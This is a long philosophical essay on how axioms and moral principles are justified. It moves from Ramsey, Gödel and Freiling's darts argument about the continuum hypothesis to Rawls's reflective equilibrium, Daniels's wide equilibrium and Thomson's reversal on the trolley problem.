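Ramsey proposed keeping the levels and dropping the orders. He noticed that the paradoxes fall into two groups. The one about sets that are not members of themselves uses only logical and mathematical ideas, and the levels are enough to prevent it. The liar paradox and the one about syllables also involve ideas about language or thought, such as naming. Ramsey thought these might come from a mistake in our ideas about language, in which case mathematics didn't need orders to prevent them. He admitted that this could sound like an excuse, since a linguist could just as easily blame the mathematics. He therefore still had to explain what had gone wrong.

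Ramsey also denied that it is always wrong to define a thing by referring to a collection that includes it. For example, we can pick out a man as the tallest in a group he belongs to. In Ramsey's theory, "m + x is a natural number" is a property of numbers like any other, so induction applies to it without the axiom of reducibility.

Ramsey removed the restriction that had made the axiom necessary, but this does not mean that he got the same mathematics from weaker assumptions. Klement points out that the axiom closely resembles a standard principle of simple type theory, the principle that every condition we can state about the things on one level determines a property or class on the next. Gödel argued in 1944 that removing the restriction is legitimate if sets and properties exist whether or not we define them, as the men in the group do. If they exist only because we define them, a definition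 that refers to all of them is circular.

Whitehead and Russell had foreseen something like this when they wrote that the ban on vicious circles might be more drastic than necessary, and that a milder ban might make the axiom unnecessary and the same theorems easier to prove. Their confidence in the theorems was well founded, but their argument for the axiom looks weaker because there is now a plausible way for the theorems to be true without it.

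Ramsey objected to this kind of argument as well as to the axiom. He held that mathematics consists of tautologies, which are true however the world is, and that it can't rest on inductive evidence. We use 2 × 2 = 4 to infer that someone with two pennies in each of two pockets has four pennies, and anyone who fully grasps the equation can see that it is true. But Ramsey admitted that some tautologies are too complicated to recognize at sight, and thought we should establish these by proof. That is reasonable when we have a proof, but a statement can be a tautology even if we have only indirect reasons to believe it.

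### Gödel's criterion

Gödel had more sympathy for Russell's approach. In a 1944 essay on Russell's logic, quoted in Ash and Clarke-Doane's *Intuition and Observation*, he wrote that Russell compared axioms to laws of nature and what is evident in logic to sense perception. On this view, axioms need not be evident in themselves, because they are justified by the evident logical claims that follow from them. Gödel thought later developments had largely supported it.

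Gödel made support from consequences a criterion for accepting axioms in his 1947 paper on Cantor's continuum problem, which asks whether there is an infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. He wrote that there might be axioms "so abundant in their verifiable consequences", so illuminating, and so powerful in solving problems that mathematicians would have to accept them at least as they accept a well-established physical theory, whether or not the axioms were intrinsically necessary.

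The 1964 version kept this passage and added a supplement, in which Gödel wrote that we have something like a perception of sets, since the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". He also described fruitfulness as a second criterion of truth, though only a probable one. The simplest case is an axiom of set theory with a consequence about whole numbers that we can check by calculation, one number after another. He did not think anyone could yet make an axiom of set theory reasonably probable in this way.

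These calculations are a limited test, because they can rule out only axioms that contradict ordinary arithmetic. Suppose an axiom implies that every whole number has some property that we can check by calculation, and we find a number without it. The calculation is a proof in arithmetic, so the axiom contradicts arithmetic. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when we add either the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is intermediate in size between the whole numbers and the real numbers, or its negation. Both would then pass the test, although at most one of them is true.

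A more impressive case involves infinite games, in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever and a rule says which sequences win for the first player. In 1970 Donald Martin proved that one player has a winning strategy whenever the set of winning sequences belongs to a broad class that includes the Borel sets, which are built up from very simple sets. His proof assumed that there is a measurable cardinal, an infinite size so large that the standard axioms can't prove it exists. In 1975 he proved the result for Borel sets from the standard axioms alone. This confirmed a substantial consequence of the earlier assumption, which is some evidence for it, although a false assumption could have had the same consequence.

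### How set theorists weigh their reasons

Gödel did not say how to weigh an axiom's results against its own plausibility. Maddy found that in practice set theorists usually combine the two. When Ernst Zermelo defended the axiom of choice in 1908, he argued that mathematicians had used it so widely, without ever stating it, that it must be self-evident. He also listed theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it. Some of the axiom's critics, including Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue, had relied on it in their own work without noticing.

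Maddy also described rules of thumb that are hard to classify as either intrinsic or extrinsic, such as "maximize", which means making the universe of sets as rich as possible. Set theorists use this rule against the axiom of constructibility, which Gödel introduced in the 1930s. The axiom limits sets to those that arise, stage by stage, through explicit definitions. It settles the continuum problem and many other open questions, but most set theorists reject it because it excludes too much, including measurable cardinals.

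In *Defending the Axioms* (2011), Maddy argued that the intuitive picture of sets is valuable because it has led mathematicians to fruitful theories. On her view, results take priority, and intrinsic reasons matter mainly as a guide to extrinsic ones. Rawls gives neither principles nor judgments this kind of priority.

### Whether anyone revised a judgment

Ash and Clarke-Doane claim that Russell's method is "just Rawls' method of reflective equilibrium", provided that the mathematical judgments it starts from are open to revision. They illustrate this with the axiom of choice. It implies the plausible statement that, given any two sets, either they are the same size or one is larger. It also implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls the same size as the first. We might reject the axiom because of the paradox,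 or we might decide that our intuitions about space are wrong. In their view, we should make whichever change would best bring our beliefs into equilibrium.

Russell allowed for revision in principle. In his 1907 lecture he gave the example of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas but is only approximately true. A good theory of gases should therefore imply that the law is nearly right, not exactly right. A set of axioms could likewise correct the mathematics we derive from it.

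With reducibility, however, the revisions were almost entirely to the logic rather than the mathematics, and nobody proposed giving up 2 + 2 = 4. When the theory of types interfered with induction and least upper bounds, Russell saved them by adding an axiom, and Ramsey by removing the orders from the theory. Both treated established mathematics much as a physicist treats reliable measurements.

The theory of types did overturn some particular judgments. For example, the set of all things that are not umbrellas is not an umbrella, so it seems to be a member of itself. Under the theory of types, saying that a set is a member of itself is meaningless. But few people had strong views about such sets, and the paradox had already shown that part of this way of talking about sets had to be given up.

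*Principia* also weakened the ordinary judgment that numbers such as 4 and 5 are different. Russell defined a number as the set of all collections of a given size, so 3 is the set of all trios. Klement shows that if only three individuals existed, there would be no collections of four or five, so 4 and 5 would both be the empty set and therefore equal. Whitehead and Russell couldn't prove from logic that there are infinitely many individuals. They assumed reducibility outright, but they made this a condition of the theorems that need it, including the one that no two numbers have the same successor. They treated the multiplicative axiom the same way. On this approach, 4 and 5 are different if there are enough individuals. This is a real revision of the original judgment, and Klement thinks the position has some merit, but Russell seems to have been disappointed by it.

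The German mathematician Hermann Weyl made a more deliberate revision in *Das Kontinuum* (1918). He shared Russell's objection to circular definitions but refused to cancel its effects with an axiom like reducibility. He therefore gave up the general principle that every set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and kept only a version for sequences. Weyl held to his objection and accepted an unwelcome consequence, as Kant did about the murderer at the door. Ramsey complained that Weyl and others were giving up fruitful methods merely because they offended "their private prejudices". The logician Solomon Feferman later argued that Weyl's approach is enough for nearly all the mathematics that scientists use, so the loss was smaller than Ramsey suggested.

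## Freiling's darts and the continuum hypothesis

When Russell's logic threatened ordinary arithmetic, it was easy to decide which to change, because nobody doubted the arithmetic. The choice is harder when a compelling intuition conflicts with an axiom that nearly all mathematicians use. In *Axioms of symmetry*, Freiling (1986) described such a conflict using a thought experiment about darts. He presented it as a simple philosophical "proof" (his quotation marks) that Cantor's continuum hypothesis is false.

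### Countable sets and well-orderings

A set is countable if it is finite or if we can list all its members as first, second, third and so on. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, because we can list them by denominator: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. The real numbers, which correspond to all the points on a line, are not countable, because any list of decimals between 0 and 1 leaves some out. Given such a list, we can write a new decimal using only 4s and 5s, whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. This decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list does not contain it.

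Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. In 1878, Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or the same size as the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can't prove or disprove it, so anyone who wants an answer needs a new assumption.

The axiom of choice, one of the standard axioms, matters when we have no rule for choosing a member from each set in a collection. If we had infinitely many pairs of shoes, we could choose every left shoe. We have no such rule for infinitely many pairs of identical socks, but by the axiom a selection still exists.

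Zermelo used the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that every set has a well-ordering, meaning an order in which every non-empty subset has a first member. The usual order of the whole numbers is a well-ordering, but the usual order of the real numbers is not, since there is no smallest real number greater than 0. Ash and Clarke-Doane note that the standard axioms are consistent with there being no definable well-ordering of the real numbers.

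### The symmetry axiom

Suppose we assign to each real number x a countable set of real numbers, f(x). Freiling's symmetry axiom says that however we do this, there are numbers x and y such that y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y). We can easily find such a pair for simple assignments. For example, if f(x) is the set of numbers that differ from x by a rational number, then 0 and the square root of 2 are such a pair.

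To support the axiom for every assignment, Freiling imagines throwing two darts at random at the line from 0 to 1, with neither throw affecting the other. The first dart lands on x, which fixes the set f(x). We can cover the first member of f(x) with an interval of length 1/200, the second with one of 1/400, the third with one of 1/800, and so on. These lengths add up to 1/100, so the second dart has at most a 1 percent chance of landing in f(x). The first interval could be as short as we like, so the chance must be zero, and we can be practically certain that the second dart's number, y, is not in f(x).

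But it shouldn't matter which dart we consider first. Freiling wrote that the number line "does not really know which dart was thrown first or second", a remark Easwaran (2012) defends in *Throwing Darts, Time, and the Infinite*. So we can be equally certain that x is not in f(y). The axiom states only that a result we would expect on every throw is possible.

The axiom guarantees one pair, but Kop (2007), in *Axioms of symmetry*, shows that it implies uncountably many. Suppose some assignment had only countably many such pairs. We could add all the numbers in those pairs to every set f(x), and the sets would still be countable, so by the axiom some pair would work for the enlarged sets. That pair would also work for the original sets, but it couldn't be one of the pairs we began with.

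### The conflict with the continuum hypothesis

If the continuum hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors. We start with any well-ordering of them. If some numbers have uncountably many predecessors, we take the first such number. Its predecessors form an uncountable set, but each of them has only countably many predecessors. By the continuum hypothesis, this set is the same size as the set of all real numbers, so we can pair its members with the real numbers and put the real numbers in the same order as their partners.

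Let f(x) be the countable set containing x and all its predecessors in this order. Of any two different numbers, one comes earlier and so lies in the other's set. No pair meets the symmetry axiom's condition, so if the axiom is true, the continuum hypothesis is false.

The converse also holds. If the continuum hypothesis is false, there is an uncountable set A of real numbers that is smaller than the set of all real numbers. Since each set f(a) is countable, the union of these sets for all a in A has no more members than A does, so some real number y is in none of them. Since f(y) is countable and A is not, some a in A is outside f(y). Then y is not in f(a) and a is not in f(y), as the symmetry axiom requires. Given the standard axioms, the symmetry axiom is therefore equivalent to the negation of the continuum hypothesis. Wacław Sierpiński had proved this in 1934, long before Freiling defended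 the axiom with darts.

### The same intuition against choice

The thought experiment doesn't seem to depend on the sets being countable, as long as they are small. Morton (2013), in *Throwing Darts at a Ruler*, states a stronger axiom, in which f(x) can be any set smaller than the set of all real numbers. But the axiom of choice gives a well-ordering in which every number has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. If f(x) again contains x and its predecessors, then for any two numbers, one lies in the other's set. This argument doesn't assume the continuum hypothesis, so the stronger axiom contradicts the axiom of choice.

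Freiling knew this, and wrote that someone who rejects the continuum hypothesis is "only two steps away" from rejecting choice. According to Kop, he kept choice and extended his axiom only to sets of measure zero, those we can cover with intervals whose total length is as small as we like. This is a reasonable place to stop, because the argument needs the second dart to have no chance of landing in f(x). Every countable set has measure zero, but the standard axioms don't settle whether every set smaller than the set of all real numbers does. Maddy reports another defense from Freiling, that we might accept an axiom just because it stops one step short of disaster. That seems weaker, since it gives us no reason to trust the intuition up to that point.

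Stopping at measure zero may not be enough. In the mailing-list discussion that Easwaran joined, Imre Leader considered a set of points, A, that doesn't have measure zero and is the smallest size such a set can be. Choice lets us order A so that the predecessors of each member form a smaller set, which must have measure zero. We throw darts at the line and count only those that land in A. Given two such darts, each should come later in the order than the other, which is impossible. Leader concluded that the paradox has nothing to do with the continuum hypothesis, which he hadn't assumed. A defender of Freiling could reply that A may have no well-defined measure, so we can't assume any dart would land in it. But critics make much the same objection to Freiling's original argument.

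### Sets without an area

The objection can be seen in a square with x along the bottom and y up the side, shaded at every point where y is in f(x). If f(x) consists of x and its countably many predecessors, each vertical line is shaded at only countably many points. Each horizontal line is shaded at all but countably many points, because only countably many numbers come before y in the order.

If the shaded region had an area, Fubini's theorem would let us calculate it by adding up slices in either direction, with the same result. But the vertical slices give 0 and the horizontal slices give 1, so the region's area is undefined. Mathematicians call such a set non-measurable. The probability that y is in f(x) would have to equal this area, so it is undefined too.

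The chance that y is in f(x) is 0 if we know only where the first dart landed, but 1 if we know only where the second landed. So whether the second dart almost surely misses f(x) depends on which dart we hold fixed. Easwaran agrees with Freiling that neither dart has priority, but concludes that we therefore have no reason to expect one result over the other.

The objection doesn't apply when the shaded region has a well-defined area. Mumford and Friedman (2026) point out in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* that the area is then zero by Fubini's theorem. The mirror image of the region, where x is in f(y), also has zero area, so almost every pair of throws misses both. The dispute is therefore only about assignments so irregular that the region's area is undefined.

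Morton puts the problem differently, arguing that two nearly certain events may be unable to happen together. If one of 1,000 people has an envelope with a black card and the rest have red cards, each person is 99.9 percent likely to have a red card, but they can't all have one. This example doesn't quite fit the darts, because small chances of a black card can add up over 1,000 people, but if two events each have probability 1, the ordinary rules give them probability 1 of happening together. Morton's objection therefore works only if at least one of the events has no defined probability, as the measurability objection implies.

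Hamkins (2012), in *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?*, explains that Freiling anticipated the measurability objection and replied that his intuition comes before measure theory and is part of our reason for accepting its rules. That is a fair point about where the rules came from, but the axiom of choice already implies that some sets of points cannot be assigned a length, so anyone who accepts it has given up some natural ideas about measure.

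### How mathematicians responded

Few set theorists accepted Freiling's argument as a solution. Maddy reports that members of the Cabal, a group of set theorists based in Southern California, thought his assumptions better suited to a universe in which the axiom of choice fails. Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, also considers the conflict with choice the main reason the argument won so few converts. According to Morton, it did persuade the mathematician Keith Devlin and the philosopher James Robert Brown. Both thought intuition alone was too weak to support the stronger axiom.

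In Hamkins's experience, many mathematicians find the symmetry axiom natural until they learn that it contradicts the continuum hypothesis, and then they all change their minds. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly withdrew one of her verdicts about a runaway trolley. Textbooks and lectures now often present the darts as a warning about non-measurable sets.

Hamkins predicts that set theorists will likewise reject any new axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis. They can use Cohen's method of forcing to turn a model of the standard axioms into one where the hypothesis is true or one where it is false. After decades of working with both kinds of model, they won't regard a principle as obvious if it fails in one kind. Hamkins compares proposing such an axiom to telling people who know Manhattan that only Brooklyn exists.

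But set theorists also study models in which the axiom of choice fails, and most still accept the axiom, so familiarity with the alternative can't be the whole explanation. Hamkins also discusses the principle that a smaller set must have fewer subsets. Many mathematicians think it obvious, but set theorists know models where it is false, and almost all refuse to make it an axiom. Hamkins suggests that if Zermelo's generation had adopted it, those models might now seem strange. If so, which beliefs mathematicians keep may depend partly on which they adopted first.

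### What each repair would cost

One option is to keep choice and reject the continuum hypothesis, as Freiling did. We would then have to explain why we trust the intuition about countable sets but not about larger ones. We would also lose a powerful assumption, from which Sierpiński deduced 82 propositions. In 1970, Donald Martin and Robert Solovay remarked that the negation of the hypothesis was not known to settle any of them. The loss matters if fruitfulness is evidence for an axiom, as Gödel's criterion implies. But Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis false because some of its consequences struck him as implausible, though Martin wrote that some set theorists couldn't see why he found them so.

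Hoek offers a way to reject the continuum hypothesis without endangering the axiom of choice. He assumes that when a wheel spins and stops, every set of possible stopping points has a chance, possibly zero, of containing the actual one. He also assumes that no single point has a positive chance, and that the chances of a countable list of mutually exclusive events add up. Stanisław Ulam proved in 1930 that these assumptions can't all be true if there are only as many points as the hypothesis allows. But if we keep choice, accepting the first assumption along with the others means that even on a perfectly balanced wheel, some sets of points must have a different chance after we rotate them, which is also hard to believe.

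Another option is to trust the intuition further and restrict the axiom of choice. Kop reports that Michiel van Lambalgen accepted the stronger symmetry axiom and rejected choice. Mumford and Friedman adopt a version with infinitely many darts, whose throwers are so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. They keep a weaker form of choice that allows an endless sequence of choices, each depending on the one before. In their system, the real numbers cannot be well-ordered, and two sets can differ in size without either being larger. They believe the mathematics most researchers do would survive.

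Their proposal would also get rid of some strange consequences of the axiom of choice. In one trick they describe, you choose a real number to put in each of infinitely many boxes. A magician opens all but one and names the number in the unopened box, with a probability of success as close to 1 as you like. The trick works only if the magician can choose one representative from each family of sequences that agree from some point on.

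Algebraists have already objected to losing the axiom of choice. Maddy reports that B. L. van der Waerden used the axiom in his influential 1930 textbook *Modern Algebra*, but Dutch colleagues persuaded him to omit it from the 1937 edition. Other algebraists protested so strongly that he restored it in 1950.

We could also keep the symmetry axiom by changing the rest of mathematics, though few mathematicians would give up so much for it. Kop proves a natural version of the axiom in L. E. J. Brouwer's intuitionistic mathematics, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. The proof relies on the principle that if a rule assigns a whole number to every infinite sequence, each number depends on only a finite part of its sequence. This principle is false in ordinary mathematics.

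Most mathematicians have instead given up the intuition in cases where the shaded region cannot be assigned an area, and left the continuum hypothesis open. They lose no theorems by doing this, and Fubini's theorem explains why the intuition is right about the assignments we can easily picture. But they must accept that a prediction can be almost certain wherever the first dart lands and still have no defined probability before anyone throws.

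## Rawls on justice and Thomson on the trolley problem

Mathematicians could limit their trust in the intuition about darts because measure theory explains where it fails. Moral philosophers rarely have such a well-established theory. Rawls therefore began with moral judgments and tried to identify which deserve some trust before anyone has a theory.

### Considered judgments

Rawls's first published article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), came partly out of his doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. In it, he compared ethics to inductive logic, four years before Goodman's book appeared. He proposed looking for moral principles behind the verdicts of competent moral judges, just as we can look for rules of evidence behind the conclusions of careful investigators.

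Rawls defines a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows ordinary facts about the world, keeps an open mind, tries to allow for personal bias, and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He leaves the judge's moral opinions out of the definition because if people counted as competent only when they accepted certain principles, their agreement would be no evidence for those principles.

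Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened or have money at stake, so Rawls also restricted which of their judgments count. A considered judgment had to meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
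4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts and heard from everyone concerned.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by deliberately applying a moral principle.

The last condition prevents circular reasoning. Someone who condemns a lie only because "lying is always wrong" can't then use that verdict as evidence for the principle.

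The next task was to find principles that anyone could apply to the same cases and reach the same verdicts. Rawls proposed seven principles and tried some of them on the Inquisition, whose defenders argued that heretics endangered other people's salvation. One principle allows us to restrict one person's interests for the sake of another's only if we have ordinary evidence that those interests conflict. The inquisitors had no such evidence, so they acted unjustly. An institution that punished people for holding unsupported beliefs would also be unjust, because such beliefs need not affect anyone else.

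Rawls set three other tests besides fitting the verdicts. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should help settle previously disputed questions, such as how to justify punishment. Finally, a principle should sometimes prevail over a judgment that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame a man for a trait he would have had whatever he chose. When someone points this out, many of them decide they were wrong to blame him. Rawls hoped we could usually explain such mistakes, perhaps by a false belief or a bias.

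In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls required only that the person judging be informed, calm and confident, with nothing to gain. He no longer excluded imaginary cases. He wrote that, for the purposes of the book, only his own views and the reader's counted. In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974), he added that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from verdicts on particular situations to abstract requirements on any moral theory.

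Rawls's examples of firm judgments are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. We are surer of these than of any theory of justice, so we use them to test theories. But Rawls called them only provisional fixed points, because we can be calm and well informed and still be wrong. We might later find a principle that explains most of our judgments and discover why we got the rest wrong.

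Critics have objected to nearly all of these filters. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), rejects the requirement of confidence. In a simplified version of his example, you have weak opinions about nine cases and a strong opinion about a tenth. One principle fits all nine weak opinions, and its rival fits only the strong one. If you discard the weak opinions at the start, you will choose the rival because nothing is left to support the first principle. The rival may be the better principle, but you would have to weigh the strong opinion against the nine weak ones to find out.

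*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy seminar, raises two more doubts. Outrage may make us better at noticing serious wrongs, and a ban on self-interested judgments is unfair to ethical egoists, who think self-interest is what matters. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that we don't need to select judgments in advance. The handout suggests treating the reasons for filtering as background theories, which we can revise like anything else. This seems right, since the claim that calm people judge better is partly a claim about psychology and may have exceptions.

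### From equal opportunity to the difference principle

Rawls applied reflective equilibrium to the question of how far luck should determine people's prospects in life. He started with formal equality of opportunity, under which any position is open to anyone able and willing to fill it. This rules out an aristocracy, where only people from certain families can become officers or judges, and most of us think that is an improvement.

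Suppose two children are equally able and ambitious, but one is a surgeon's daughter and the other a cleaner's. No law keeps the cleaner's daughter out of medical school, but her own school is bad and she has to leave it at sixteen to earn money. Most people judge this unfair, but formal equality of opportunity permits it, so we have to revise either the principle or the judgment. Rawls revised the principle. His fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Meeting this requirement might take good free schools and limits on inherited wealth.

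It seems unfair that the cleaner's daughter has a worse chance because children do nothing to deserve their parents' class. But they do nothing to deserve their talents either. Suppose two children grow up on the same street and go to the same school, but one has a gift for mathematics that later earns her ten times the other's income. If luck makes the class difference unfair, it should make this difference unfair too. Rawls thought that anyone troubled by one kind of luck would, on reflection, be troubled by the other. He added that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing.

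Rawls's theory conflicts with the common judgment that gifted people deserve whatever their gifts can earn, so he replaced that judgment with the weaker claim that people are entitled to what the rules have promised them. A surgeon who trained for ten years on the promise of a high salary has a right to that salary, but she had no prior right to rules that pay surgeons so much.

It may seem to follow that everyone should have the same income. But higher pay can encourage people to train for difficult jobs, and the results may benefit everybody. Suppose a society has equal numbers of surgeons and cleaners and can choose among three arrangements, with annual incomes in thousands of dollars:

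| | Surgeons | Cleaners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate inequality | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Large inequality | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |

Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off. Rawls would therefore choose moderate inequality, which gives the cleaners 30, although large inequality has the highest average. So he ended up allowing talent to affect incomes, provided that the worst off benefit as much as possible.

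Rawls's official argument is a different one, based on the original position, an imaginary meeting at which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls thought they would compare the worst outcome under each set of principles and choose the set whose worst outcome was best. People who didn't know whether they would be surgeons or cleaners would then choose moderate inequality.

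The two arguments are closely connected, because we hide people's talents from them only if we already think that talent shouldn't settle their prospects. Rawls acknowledged this. Mikhail (2011) explains in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that Rawls first introduced reflective equilibrium as a way of testing descriptions of the original position. If people in the original position, as we described it, would accept religious persecution, we would probably change the description. In other cases we might trust the description and change our judgment. We reach equilibrium when the conditions of the choice seem reasonable and the principles chosen agree with our judgments.

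A critic can resist the step from class to talent. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. I don't deserve my eyesight, for instance, but it doesn't follow that other people have a claim on it. A critic could also reverse Rawls's argument and say that if undeserved talent may determine incomes, then class privilege can't be wrong just because it is undeserved. The critic would then need another objection to class privilege, perhaps that it wastes ability or treats some children with contempt. We can't consistently object to all undeserved advantages while accepting the advantages of talent, but consistency alone doesn't determine which view to give up.

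### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

A person is in narrow reflective equilibrium when her principles agree with her initial judgments after only minor changes to the judgments. She is in wide reflective equilibrium when they agree after she has also weighed rival principles, the arguments for them and the relevant background theories. Someone who only adjusted a few judgments to fit her belief in formal equality of opportunity would be in narrow equilibrium, while someone who had also thought through Rawls's questions about luck would be closer to wide equilibrium, whatever she decided. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind.

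Norman Daniels gave the distinction its standard form in 1979. On his account, narrow equilibrium involves two sets of beliefs and wide equilibrium adds another:

- (a) the considered moral judgments that a person accepts at a given time
- (b) general moral principles that organize those judgments economically
- (c) background theories that support or undermine the principles.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give an example of how a background theory can matter. Rawls assumed that people are so separate that one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons are less deep than we think. If he is right, a loss to me for your benefit may be more like a trip to the dentist, where I accept pain now for my benefit later. Parfit's theory therefore supports principles that aim at the greatest total benefit, while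 Rawls's assumption counts against them.

A person can also revise the background theory. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman, Oona, who thinks that hard work deserves a reward, but also that nobody is responsible for their actions because all actions have prior causes. At first this seems to favor the utilitarian principle of dividing resources to maximize well-being, which doesn't require anyone to deserve anything. But Oona is surer of her moral views than of her metaphysics, so she is willing to modify it. She also decides that hard work *entitles* people to a reward, which is a weaker claim than that they deserve one. She ends up with a principle much like Rawls's.

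Mikhail accepts Daniels's definitions as far as they go but disputes his account of the method's purpose. In 1974 Rawls described the moral theorist as an observer who works out the structure of other people's moral views. He called this an investigation of human psychology, whether the equilibrium sought was wide or narrow. Daniels took wide equilibrium to be a way of choosing between moral theories, and denied that its subject is psychology. Mikhail calls this a "terminological sleight of hand", because Daniels changed the subject while keeping Rawls's terms. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* adds that Rawls argued in his 1974 article that moral theory is largely independent of other parts of philosophy, including theories of personal identity, whereas Daniels wanted moral theory to draw on them.

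Mikhail seems to be right about the 1974 article. But describing people's moral views accurately doesn't justify them, just as describing Professor Coppée's reasoning accurately wouldn't justify his belief in the gambler's fallacy. Mikhail replies that the same principles can both describe our sense of justice and be rational, and he takes the original position to be Rawls's argument that they are rational. Most later philosophers have followed Daniels. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report that Rawls removed some of the psychological language when he revised *A Theory of Justice*.

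### When a background theory adds nothing

Probability theory could correct the gambler because it had support of its own. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows a background theory without such support. A woman called Ruth is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and so accepts the principle that a just society makes sure that nobody is. She then claims that two background theories also support the principle: that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody is ever responsible for their choices. Together they imply that nobody should be badly off, so the principle seems to have gained a new source of support.

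But suppose Ruth thinks nobody is responsible for their choices because otherwise some people could justly be very badly off, which she can't believe. Her theory of responsibility then rests on the conviction she started with, so she has counted that conviction twice in support of the principle. If she had accepted the theory because of evidence about the brain, it would have given the principle some further support.

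Daniels's independence constraint excludes cases like Ruth's. It requires that some of the considered judgments supporting the background theories differ non-trivially from those supporting the principles. D. W. Haslett objected that this encourages people to hold back some judgments to use later as fresh evidence. Knight replies that nobody has to hold anything back. A judgment that supports the principle still counts in its favor, but the background theory needs support from something else.

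A harder problem is telling which judgments support what. The seminar handout points out that in equilibrium the principles agree with all of a person's considered judgments, so all of those judgments might seem to support them, with none left over. We could instead look at how the person came to hold each belief, but people often don't know. Daniels argued that Rawls's theory of the person passes the test. But someone might believe in the separateness of persons mainly because it seems wrong to sacrifice one person to benefit others, and that judgment already counts against utilitarianism without the theory.

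### Thomson and the bystander

Whether we may sacrifice one person for several others is also the subject of the trolley problem, which Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from an example that Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen on the track. The problem depends on comparing three cases:

- Driver: the driver can steer the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.
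- Bystander: the trolley has no driver, but a passer-by can throw a switch that sends it onto the side track.
- Footbridge: a passer-by can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

Most people think that the driver must turn the trolley, that the bystander may turn it, and that nobody may push the man off the bridge. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson agreed about the bystander, and so had to explain why he may kill one person to save five when the passer-by on the bridge may not. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she changed her mind and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

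Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs this change of mind in eight steps that alternately adjust the principles and the judgments. At the start, the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone explains why we may not push the man, but it conflicts with Thomson's judgment about the bystander. In 1985 she had kept the judgment and rejected the principle.

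She could have restored consistency by giving up the judgment, but Rechnitzer argues that this would not yet have been justified. The judgment is strong, most people seem to share it, and it was one of only five commitments in the starting position. Nothing so far had shown it to be false. The bystander also resembles the driver, who must turn the trolley, at least as much as he resembles someone pushing a man off a bridge.

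Thomson looked for further cases instead. In the most important one, the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. She thinks he doesn't have to, because nobody is required to die for five strangers. But if he is unwilling to die for them, she thinks it would be wrong for him to kill the workman for them. He would be forcing someone else to make the sacrifice for his good deed, like a person who steals money to give to Oxfam.

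Thomson then returns to the original case, where the bystander can't sacrifice himself. If he would have refused to do so anyway, she sees no reason why he should now be free to kill the workman. Suppose instead that he would gladly have sacrificed himself if he could. The workman still isn't required to be so generous, and the bystander can't assume that the workman would agree to die. Thomson concludes that this bystander may not turn the trolley either. Since every bystander is either willing to sacrifice himself or not, no bystander may turn it.

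If she is right, there is no difference between Bystander and Footbridge to explain. The driver must still turn the trolley, because otherwise he will kill five people, whereas the bystander would only let them die. Kamm (2024) discusses whether this distinction between killing and letting die removes the problem.

Rechnitzer thinks that by this point Thomson had good reason to change her mind. The principle now agreed with judgments about several cases very similar to Bystander, and only the original judgment conflicted with it. Rechnitzer also notes that we can accept Thomson's conclusion and still feel that the bystander may turn the trolley, since a person can commit to a view without losing the intuition against it.

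The argument about the generous bystander is weaker than this suggests. The workman in Driver hasn't agreed to die either, and Thomson thinks the driver must turn the trolley anyway. To explain the difference, she has to say that the driver would otherwise be killing five people, while the bystander would only be letting them die. But the original question was whether that distinction should decide the bystander's case. Her verdict on the generous bystander therefore seems to depend on the principle it is supposed to support, much as Ruth's theory of responsibility depended on her first conviction.

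Rechnitzer also concludes that Thomson did not reach reflective equilibrium. Rechnitzer sets six conditions. The principles and judgments must agree, the person must have good reasons for any judgments she has changed, and some of the final judgments must be credible on their own. The principles should also be reasonably simple and general, background theories should support the whole position, and the position should be at least as plausible as the alternatives. Thomson's position does fairly well on the first four. But she didn't use background theories or compare her position with a developed alternative, and she relied heavily on the distinction between killing and letting die without defending it.

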